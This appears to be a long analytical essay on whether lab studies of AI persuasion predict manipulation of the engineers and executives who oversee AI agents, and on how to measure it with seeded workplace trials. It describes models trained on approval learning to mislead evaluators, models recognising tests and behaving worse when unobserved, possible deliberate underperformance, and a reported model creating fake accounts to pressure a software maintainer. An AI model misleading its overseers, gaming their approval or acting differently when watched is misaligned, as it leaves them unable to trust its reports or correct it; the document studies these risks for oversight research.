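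Newer AI models have raised $a$. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. Four models that were current in August 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. When they argued against a higher minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points. A fault had left the advertisement for that issue blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from the 2025 study to fit the new sample. The earlier finding that chatbots merely match campaign advertisements therefore no longer holds, but the increase in $a$ doesn't make voters any more willing to start a conversation.

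Overseers are easier to reach than voters. The engineer reads the agent's messages because it is her job, so $p$ is close to 1 and the agent doesn't have to pay to reach her. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the typical 14 minutes of conversation in their studies of political opinion would be hard to obtain outside a paid survey, but 14 minutes is a small part of a day's work with a coding agent. They also list people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to influence. Tappin's argument is about influencing the public, but such a system would not need to reach many people, because a release may depend on one person's approval.

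The engineer knows that she is reading an AI's words, but this may not help her much. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a human. Neither chatbot was arguing about its own release, a topic that might make people more suspicious.

The receive-and-accept model is more useful for people further from the system. An executive who reads the engineer's assessment, or an official who reads the company's filing, may never see anything the agent wrote. The agent's claims reach them only if someone repeats them, though the claims then carry that person's authority.

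Even the engineer doesn't read everything, but her inattention could make the problem worse. A voter who ignores a chatbot keeps her old opinion, whereas an engineer who reads the two pages the agent wrote and skips the logs has only the agent's version of what happened.

### From published nudges to government programmes

Effects that look large in published research can be much smaller when an organisation puts the same idea into practice. The best-known comparison concerns nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded reminder, without changing the options. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. The 126 included every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The average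 nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 2 points, and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 3 points. A positive result is statistically significant only if the estimate exceeds about 5.9 points ($1.96 \times 3$). If journals accept only significant positive results, every published estimate is at least about three times the true effect, even though no team did anything wrong. Most of the remaining difference arose because the government units' nudges covered different topics and used different methods.

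Selective publication is probably a smaller problem in the research on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each ran experiments with thousands of people, and both teams registered their plans before collecting data. Selective publication of developers' own tests could even understate the danger, since a company has little commercial reason to publicise that its model is unusually manipulative.

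The nudge figures still give a rough idea of what a sceptic might expect. The full difference between journals and government is 7.3 points. Removing the 70% due to selective publication leaves a journal effect of about 3.6 points:

$$8.7 - 0.7 \times 7.3 \approx 3.6$$

The government effect of 1.4 points is about 40% of that, compared with 16% of the original 8.7. In the invented experiment with 200 engineers, the agent's account raised average confidence by 10 points, from 70% to 80%. If only 40% of this effect carried over to real oversight, average confidence would be 74%, and if only 16% did, it would be just under 72%. Both figures are below a 75% requirement for release, which the full effect would meet. In the earlier notation for the change of setting, the sceptic's $\theta$ is between −8.4 and −6.

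This is a serious argument for discounting the laboratory results, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be, because members of the public who receive a reminder from a government office have little in common with an engineer reading about her own project. The nudge trials do show that a drop of this size can happen in practice. A small effect also matters less for oversight than for mass persuasion. A government that contacts millions of people can change many thousands of outcomes with an effect of 1.4 points, but a company makes few release decisions, and an effect that small would change only the close ones.

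Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about giving to the same charity. Fading helps an overseer with decisions that take months or that someone later reopens, but the engineer signs within the hour, when the effect is strongest.

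### Little evidence of manipulation at scale

If AI could manipulate people as easily in daily life as in experiments, some signs of it might be visible by now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews the research on general-purpose AI. It found that AI-generated content can measurably change beliefs in experiments but that there is still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The report also calls for more research under realistic conditions and acknowledges that ethical concerns make this difficult.

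How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would have been to notice. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that manipulation is or isn't happening in some setting, and then hears of no cases. If the monitoring there would detect it 90% of the time, the silence should lower their estimate from 50% to about 9%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09$$

If the monitoring would detect it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to just 49%.

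Oversight is probably nearer the second case. A finding about manipulation at scale concerns the public, and would not capture a system that influenced six engineers and an executive. The company also could not rely on those people to report what had happened. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An engineer who signs off because of a false sentence about the test environment does not know she was misled, and the company's records will show an ordinary approval.

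## The case that laboratories understate the danger

AI manipulation may be more effective in real oversight than in the laboratory, whereas discounting the laboratory results assumes it is less effective. An engineer's coding agent may be better trained to win her approval than an experiment's chatbot is to win a stranger's, and it has many more chances to do so. If so, an effect measured on participants recruited through Prolific is closer to a lower limit on the effect in real oversight than an upper one.

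### Harms that researchers can't cause

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm by undermining a person's reasoning, whatever she then decides. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or choice is bad for her. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues counted much smaller outcomes, such as giving up part of a bonus for an invented supplement. They did so mainly for reasons of research ethics, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people.

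They also argue that small harms are worth measuring because they can add up to a large one across a society. This reasoning works for influence over the public. If a chatbot leads a million people to lose three dollars each, the total loss is three million dollars, so an experiment with three-dollar bonuses measures roughly the right thing. But the engineer's company could suffer one large harm if she wrongly signs off once, and adding up lost bonuses doesn't show how likely she is to do that.

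Serious consequences give people a reason to check, but they could also make manipulation easier by giving an AI more opportunity to use fear and false urgency. A participant choosing between two sleep tablets has less to fear than an engineer who believes her team will lose a contract if it misses a release slot. An agent with access to the team's messages could mention the contract to pressure her.

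The experiments also leave out some methods that an agent in a workplace could use. Akbulut and colleagues studied one person talking to one model in text, and they acknowledge that group manipulation, voice and video, and highly personalised influence need further study. An agent that works with a team could give three engineers the same false explanation, and each would then hear two colleagues confirm it.

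These gaps justify a wider range of possible effects, or a larger $M$ in the earlier notation. They don't prove that the real effect is larger, because they don't determine whether $\theta$ is positive or negative. That conclusion requires some reason why deployed models would be better at influencing their overseers than tested models are at influencing strangers.

### Training on the judges' approval

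One possible reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters sometimes can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct. If both get the same reward, training encourages answers that look correct, whether or not they are.

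Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, 35 Upwork freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In a programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

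The correct answers to the reading questions came from several people working without a time limit, so they are a fair stand-in for better-informed judgment. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
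| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, yet evaluators approved its outputs more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the setup.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the programming result. The model's wrong programs typically failed a student's first test before training, but afterward they could pass all three to five of the student's tests.

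The reward helps to explain this. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass the kind of test these evaluators tended to write. If the engineer and her colleagues usually check the totals in a report and read only the first explanation of a failure, an agent trained on their approval could likewise learn to make those parts convincing. An experiment in which strangers discuss farm subsidies would not detect that skill.

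Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, which may also make the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### A failed replication

The reading results have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86–88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Wen told them that the passage was deliberately left out of the reward model's input because human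 judges in an earlier study had not had the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information to use.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the language model learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

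Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had lost part of their text, though they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain a model on the programming task. A tight limit on answer length may also have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check.

The 24-point rise is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The 18-point rise for programs is less doubtful, but it comes from ten students and a small, old model. Chandna and colleagues still accept the general concern, and say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already led commercial systems to mislead people. The engineer is a user, so the concern applies to her if her company trains the agent on her reactions.

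Their criticism also gives a reason to check how engineers in such a company rate the agent's reports. If they rate them without opening the logs, the reward comes from judges who lack the facts, as it did in the reading task. But the agent has the logs, unlike a model that sees only the start of a passage, so it could earn approval by describing them accurately. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether accurate reports get better ratings than reassuring ones.

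### Models that recognise a test

A laboratory result could also be too low because the model behaved differently in the test. Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the study's three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well the models would recognise a test without being asked.

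A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. In all six, the internal activity differed between test questions and ordinary requests, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote about being tested.

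Some of this ability is shallow. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models relied heavily on the formatting of standard tests, and that some did about as well as chance when formatting was no longer a reliable clue. A live conversation with a crowd worker doesn't look like a standard test, although a secret instruction to promote an invented fund may also be a clue.

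A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the results only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios when Anthropic suppressed its tendency to mention that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers.

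Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose a model uses manipulative tactics in 2% of conversations that it takes for tests and 10% of those that it takes for real. It suspects a test in 80% of laboratory conversations and 10% of conversations at work. The researchers would then measure a propensity of 3.6%, while the engineer's company would experience 9.2%:

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%, \qquad 0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 9.2\%$$

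Laboratories can also overstate the danger, because a model may behave worse if it believes that no real people are involved. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though no harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The maintainer, like an overseer, had to decide whether to approve an AI's work.

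Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

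Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it might not if the models recognised the test.

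In manipulation experiments, a model's recognising the test is mainly a problem for measures of propensity. To measure efficacy, researchers usually instruct the model to persuade people, so a model that recognises the test can still follow its instructions. But the efficacy result would be too low if the model deliberately did badly to hide how persuasive it was.

### Two hundred decisions

A company may release only a few models a year, but its overseers make many smaller decisions. The engineer also decides whether to accept the agent's code, give the agent access to another system or dismiss a warning about it. If she makes one such decision each working day, she will make 200 in about ten months.

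Suppose that each time there is a 1% chance of the agent steering her into a decision that goes against her better-informed judgment. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one wrongly steered decision is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} = 1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

An effect that looks negligible in a single conversation would therefore probably cause at least one error within the year, and two on average. A study in which each participant talks to a chatbot only once can't measure how these errors add up.

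The 87% depends heavily on treating her decisions as independent. Decisions about the same agent are not independent, because she may rely on the same false belief many times. Suppose her 200 decisions come in 10 groups of 20, and in each group the agent steers her wrongly either every time or never. The chance of any error falls to about 10% ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), but errors come 20 at a time, so the average number is still two. Earlier decisions could also affect how carefully she checks later ones. If she catches the agent in one false explanation, she will probably check the next few more carefully, although months of trouble-free work may make her check less.

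She can also reverse many of the decisions, for example by withdrawing the agent's access or restoring an earlier version of the code. If she and her colleagues undo nine out of ten wrongly steered decisions before they cause damage, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one lasting error in 200 decisions falls to 18%. Release to every customer is harder to undo, because some of the harm may happen before anyone withdraws the agent.

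The 1% itself is an assumption, and none of the experiments so far supports it. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one error in 200 independent decisions would be only 2%. The usual experiments are too small to say which figure is closer. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For an outcome that about half of the participants show, reducing the margin to one point would take two groups of about 19,000 people:

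$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{19{,}208} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{19{,}208}} \approx 0.01$$

A developer could recruit that many crowd workers at some expense, but it doesn't have 38,000 overseers to put through the same experiment.

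## The case for measuring influence where oversight happens

The sceptics think an AI is less persuasive in real oversight than in the laboratory, and their critics think it is more persuasive. A third view is that nobody yet knows which is right. If so, an effect of 10 points on crowd workers is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect on an engineer overseeing an AI, and the way to find out is to measure influence on people doing real oversight work.

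Research on AI managers, meaning software that assigns or evaluates people's work, suggests that a study's method can affect whether it finds harm, benefit or no significant difference. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, compared two common kinds of study. People who had to imagine an AI manager typically expected to lose autonomy and motivation, while workers who already had one were often more positive, and some felt empowered. Either result could be wrong, because people are bad at predicting their own feelings, and workers who fear for their jobs may say what their employer wants to hear. Dong and colleagues then ran a field experiment in which 504 workers on Mechanical Turk had either an AI or a human manager. They found no significant difference in the workers' performance, motivation, commitment or how fairly they felt treated.

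### What an artificial experiment can show

Laboratory results are still useful. In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, Mook argued that critics often fault experiments for failing to do something the researchers never intended them to do. Many experiments test what a theory predicts for the laboratory itself. Others show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. W. W. Norton's textbook *The Criteria of Sound Research* gives Stanley Milgram's obedience study as an example. Few people will ever have an authority figure order them to hurt someone, but the study still helps explain why people have obeyed such orders.

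In experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations with a model increased people's belief in a false conspiracy theory. This shows that such persuasion is possible, even if the participants or setting were unusual.

But Mook's defence covers only claims about what can happen. W. W. Norton also points out that external validity is critical when a study is supposed to apply directly to events outside it. A test that informs a release decision is that kind of study, though how much external validity matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude.

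The safest use of laboratory measurements is as a warning. If a new model changed the minds of 90% of crowd workers, its developer would have good reason to check how its engineers review that model's work. A false alarm would lead only to some extra checking.

Using laboratory results to rank models is also reasonable, if the models' effects change by a similar proportion in real oversight. Suppose model A has an effect of 30 points in the laboratory and model B an effect of 20. If real oversight halves both effects, A is still ahead by 15 to 10. But if B's developer has trained it on engineers' approval, B's effect in real oversight might rise to 30 while A's falls to 15, which would reverse the ranking. A laboratory ranking is therefore more trustworthy for two versions of one model, with similar training and the same access to tools, than for models from different companies.

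A laboratory result can't establish that overseers are safe from manipulation. One positive result is enough to show that a model can manipulate someone, but a negative result doesn't rule out manipulation of other groups or by other methods. Google's trial of Gemini 3 Pro, for example, studied the public, and Google's report doesn't cite it as evidence that the model wouldn't mislead Google's own staff.

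Making the laboratory look more like an office might not fix this. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article about experiments on aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation and their own actions than on how realistic the setting looks. A crowd worker using an exact copy of the engineer's screen could still know that no customer would receive the agent.

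### Direction and size

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its direction, which requires less evidence. Someone testing a theory may need only the direction, but someone weighing costs and benefits needs the size. In the earlier example, engineers with a plain table of results were 70% confident on average, and the company required 75% for release. If the company knows only that the agent's account raises confidence, it can't tell whether the average would be 71% or 80%, and so can't tell whether the account would change the decision.

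To test whether an effect has the same direction in another setting, Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately varying the study, for example by measuring several outcomes or recruiting different kinds of people. Researchers using this method assume that the target effect lies between the smallest and largest effects they measured. Under that assumption, if every measured effect is positive, the target effect is too. A strict version of the test requires each effect to be statistically significant on its own. A more flexible version requires the effect to be positive in at least a chosen number of cases, such as three out of four.

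In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, explicit steering moved all four outcomes in the same direction. The effect was smallest for donations, the only outcome that cost money, and that small rise could be due to chance, so the studies fail the strict test. Signing off on a release is more serious than any of the four outcomes, so the effect on it may fall outside the measured range, in which case the method supports no conclusion.

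Egami and Hartman discuss a similar difficulty in a 2015 experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. The experiment found that fear made people less willing to dissent. The researcher could not safely have participants attend opposition meetings, so she asked hypothetical questions and recorded whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. If fear has a much smaller effect on dangerous dissent than on wearing a wristband, the assumption that the effect carries over fails. Manipulation researchers also have to choose between an outcome they can measure safely and the one they care about.

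Even the direction can change between subject areas, as it did when the AI under non-explicit steering did worse than the health cards.

### Reweighting the participants

Statisticians have a standard method for estimating the size of an effect in a different group of people. Suppose an AI raises the share of people who accept a false explanation by 20 percentage points among novices and by 5 among experts. The average effect then depends on how many of each are in the group. With 90% novices it is 18.5 points, and with 90% experts it is 6.5:

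$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 5 = 18.5, \qquad 0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 5 = 6.5$$

Researchers with the mostly novice sample can therefore estimate the effect on a mostly expert workforce without running a new experiment. They weight each person by their group's share of the workforce divided by its share of the sample. Experts make up 90% of the workforce but only 10% of the sample, so each expert counts nine times and each novice counts one ninth.

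This adjustment makes the estimate less precise. Say the sample has 1,000 people, so only 100 are experts, with 50 in each group. For an outcome that about half of the participants show, the margin of error on the original 18.5 points is about 6 points either way. On the reweighted 6.5 points, it is about 18:

$$1.96\sqrt{0.1^2 \times \frac{2 \times 0.25}{450} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{2 \times 0.25}{50}} \approx 0.18$$

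The weights could also be based on the wrong characteristic. EGAP warns that when an effect differs between two types of people, something the researchers didn't measure may be the cause. The experts in the sample might resist the AI because they are older or read more slowly, rather than because of their expertise. Reweighting by expertise would then give the wrong answer for a team of young experts who read quickly.

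Reweighting fails completely when the sample includes nobody of the relevant type. The engineer has worked with her agent for seven months. If everyone on her team has done so and nobody in the laboratory has, the weight for people like her is 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Months of use may have made experts check less, so that the effect on them is 25 points, or taught them the agent's weaknesses, so that the effect is zero. The laboratory data would be the same in either case, and a researcher who reweighted by expertise alone would report 6.5 points.

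Egami and Hartman treat a feature that never varies within a study as part of its context. Their example is a voter-turnout experiment run only in a district that one party is certain to win. To apply the result to a competitive district, researchers must assume they have measured every feature through which the district changes the effect. Random assignment within the experiment can't make that assumption true. For the engineer, those features might include fatigue and pressure from colleagues as well as trust.

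### Practitioners' experience

Researchers have met many of these problems in similar experiments called human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task, usually by assigning the access at random. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies in July and August 2025, out of 53 they had approached. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants, and six were mainly about biology or biological risks.

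Recruitment was a common difficulty. One interviewee had studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another thought that a complete novice might get little from an AI today but succeed after six months of learning to use it. So even a study of the right professionals can misjudge them if they have the wrong amount of experience with AI.

The system can also change during a study. One team saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, and they could no longer access the earlier version. Such changes are more likely in longer studies, which is a problem for measuring the effect of months of use. Longer and more realistic studies also make it harder to keep the groups apart. In a workplace trial, an engineer with the plain table could ask a colleague what the agent had written, or ask the agent directly.

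One interviewee warned that finding no uplift along one route to a misuse scenario doesn't rule out uplift along others. Similarly, an agent that fails to mislead engineers about test results in a trial might still mislead them about its access to other systems. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs, because making a study more realistic often makes the cause of its results less certain.

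### What the European code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, requires companies that sign up to run evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results are a good enough guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may show this by documenting the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from the real world.

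Documentation is a low standard for measurements of manipulation. A developer could accurately record that its participants were crowd workers who had never used the model at work, but this would not reduce the uncertainty about the model's effect on engineers. The definition also refers to the model's behaviour, whereas efficacy depends equally on people's behaviour.

Other parts of the Code of Practice apply more directly to oversight. Its description of harmful manipulation covers influence on "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and an executive who approves a release is arguably one of those decision-makers. Companies must also test a model with tools and software equivalent to those it will have in use, which for a coding agent would mean more than a chat window. But the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and evaluators could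 observe seven months of trust in that time only by recruiting people who already have it.

### Planting faults in ordinary work

Overseers who already use the system can be studied at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, which leaves it disconnected from what overseers do. One way to close this gap is a seeded trial, in which researchers place known errors in people's ordinary work and measure how many those people catch.

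Other fields already test people on the job. Airport X-ray machines can add the image of a weapon to a real bag's scan to test whether the screener notices. Companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people click the link.

For the engineer's company, the planted fault might be a log entry showing that a monitoring program was disabled. To separate the agent's influence from the engineers' general carelessness, the researchers could randomly assign half of the reviews a plain table of results and the other half the agent's account, as in the earlier example.

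*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of check in scientific work. The researchers first establish the right answer independently and keep a verified original. They then introduce a single known change and compare a neutral review with one in which the reviewer is explicitly told to audit the work. The same comparison would help explain why engineers miss the disabled monitor. If they find it when told to look for faults but miss it in an ordinary review, they have the necessary knowledge and aren't using it.

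The choice of which faults to plant also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but an agent seeking approval could easily leave something out, so a trial that planted only false statements would miss an important case.

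Some cases should contain no fault, because an engineer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and says that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A workplace trial would face the same uncertainty, and if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones, the engineers would look more careful than they are.

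The company would also have to decide whether the researchers should instruct the agent to hide the fault. If they do, they measure how well the agent can mislead engineers, as explicit steering does in the laboratory. If they let it write freely, they measure its ordinary influence, but most of its accounts may be honest, so the trial would need many more cases. In either version, the agent might recognise the planted fault as a test.

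### How many decisions a trial needs

The main practical obstacle is the number of overseers. Suppose engineers wrongly approve 5% of faulty cases with the plain table and 10% with the agent's account. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about 435 decisions in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.075 \times 0.925} + 0.842\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90}\right)^2}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 435$$

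This assumes that every decision comes from a different person. A company would more likely ask each engineer to make several, and one person's decisions tend to be alike, because someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss the next. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises by a factor of 2.9:

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9, \qquad 435 \times 2.9 \approx 1{,}260$$

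That is about 1,260 decisions from 63 people in each group, or 126 people in total. The researchers could use fewer people if each engineer reviewed ten cases with the table and ten with the agent's account, because each person's general carelessness would affect both conditions equally and mostly cancel out.

| Design | Decisions in each condition | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per person | 435 | 870 |
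| 20 decisions per person, all in one condition | About 1,260 | 126 |
| 20 decisions per person, ten in each condition | About 390 | 40 |

The last design works only if the agent's account sways everyone to a similar degree and if reviewing one type of case doesn't change how a person reviews the other. For example, an engineer who finds a disabled monitor in a plain table might start checking for one whenever they read an agent's account.

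A large AI company could find 40 or even 126 engineers, but the trial would be slow. If each engineer makes 20 decisions a month and one case in ten has a planted fault, it would take ten months for each to reach 20 faulty cases. By then, the company may have replaced the model.

Few organisations have nearly that many senior decision-makers. If four executives each take part in three release decisions a year, they make 12 individual decisions a year, so collecting 870 would take more than 72 years even if the decisions were uncorrelated. Several companies could pool their executives' decisions, but their models and review procedures differ, so the combined average might not describe any one company. Researchers could also give executives realistic invented cases in a workshop, but the executives would know that nothing depended on their answers.

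### Logs and second judgments

A company can learn something from its existing records without planting anything. Its software can log whether an engineer opened the raw results, how long she spent on them and whether she ran her own tests. The company could then compare reviews where the agent wrote a confident account with reviews where it didn't. Published approval logs from coding tools show some of these patterns.

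Logs alone can't show whether an agent's confident writing causes engineers to spend less time on a case. The agent may write more confidently when a case is simple, and engineers may sensibly spend less time on simple cases. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using the way companies introduce new products. A company often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so some teams get it earlier. If the order depends on something like server capacity, the teams still waiting can serve as a control group. But if the keenest teams go first, the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of their enthusiasm. A staged introduction also has the advantage of studying the overseers themselves.

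Records of behaviour still don't show whether a decision was right. To assess that, the company could ask experts to remake a random sample of past decisions, giving them the full logs and several days for each, but no account from the agent. Their verdicts would estimate what someone better informed would have decided. The experts should not know what the engineer decided or what happened after the release, since knowing about a later accident would make almost any fault look obvious.

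The experts will make mistakes too, and these tend to hide the agent's influence. Suppose wrong approvals again make up 5% of cases with the table and 10% with the account. The experts recognise 80% of the wrong approvals and mistakenly condemn 3% of the correct decisions. The company would then measure

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.03 \times 95\% = 6.85\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.03 \times 90\% = 10.7\%$$

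The true difference of 5 points has shrunk to less than 4, so detecting it requires a larger trial. A second panel of experts could judge some of the same cases to show how often the experts disagree. If the experts use the same AI system to read the logs, their verdicts may contain the same error as the engineer's.

### Consent and disclosure

A seeded trial deceives people about their own work. Akbulut and colleagues also deceived their participants, but an ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study, and participants could quit and lose only a few dollars. An engineer may not feel free to refuse a trial that her employer runs, and she might reasonably fear that a missed fault will appear in her next performance review.

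The company could ask engineers for general consent in advance, telling them that some of the year's cases will contain planted faults but not which ones. It could promise to keep individual results from their managers, and explain each planted fault soon afterwards. These protections should also make the results more accurate, because engineers who expect to be punished for mistakes will probably change their behaviour during the trial.

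Announcing the trial would make some engineers more careful, so the measured error rate would be lower than normal. If the company keeps planting faults permanently, this is a benefit, because the extra care becomes part of normal work. But if it runs a single trial and stops, it shouldn't assume that the low error rate will last.

The researchers also need a reliable way to stop a case after a wrong approval, so that no customer receives a version with a planted fault. They should not plant false information in a document for a regulator, even briefly, without the regulator's agreement. Officials and outside evaluators would have to volunteer for their own trials.

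Someone has to keep the list of planted faults, and a company has an interest in how the results look. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. An outside evaluator with employee-like access, such as METR at Anthropic, could hold the list and report the results. It would then know whether the company had quietly dropped the cases its engineers kept getting wrong.

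## Whether professional knowledge protects overseers

Until companies run seeded trials on their own engineers, the nearest evidence comes from doctors, recruiters, bankers and officials. Sceptics of the laboratory results expect these professionals to resist what sways crowd workers. Three kinds of knowledge could help them. An overseer may know the subject, as the engineer knows software tests. She may know how AI systems fail, for example that agents sometimes report unfinished tasks as finished. She may also know that the system in front of her could be trying to steer her.

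Knowing about tests could help the engineer recognize that a faulty test environment would not produce these eight failures. Knowing how agents fail could help her decide which part of the logs to open. Knowing that she might be a target would give her a reason to open them at all, which seven months of ordinary work with the agent may never have done.

Most studies of professionals used wrong advice, not an AI with a goal. A wrong suggestion about an X-ray doesn't change when the doctor doubts it, but an AI agent trying to get an engineer's approval could answer her objections, or mislead her only where she rarely checks. Professionals who accept simple errors would probably accept some deliberate deception too, but it's much less clear that those who reject simple errors would see through an agent that adapts to them.

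### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

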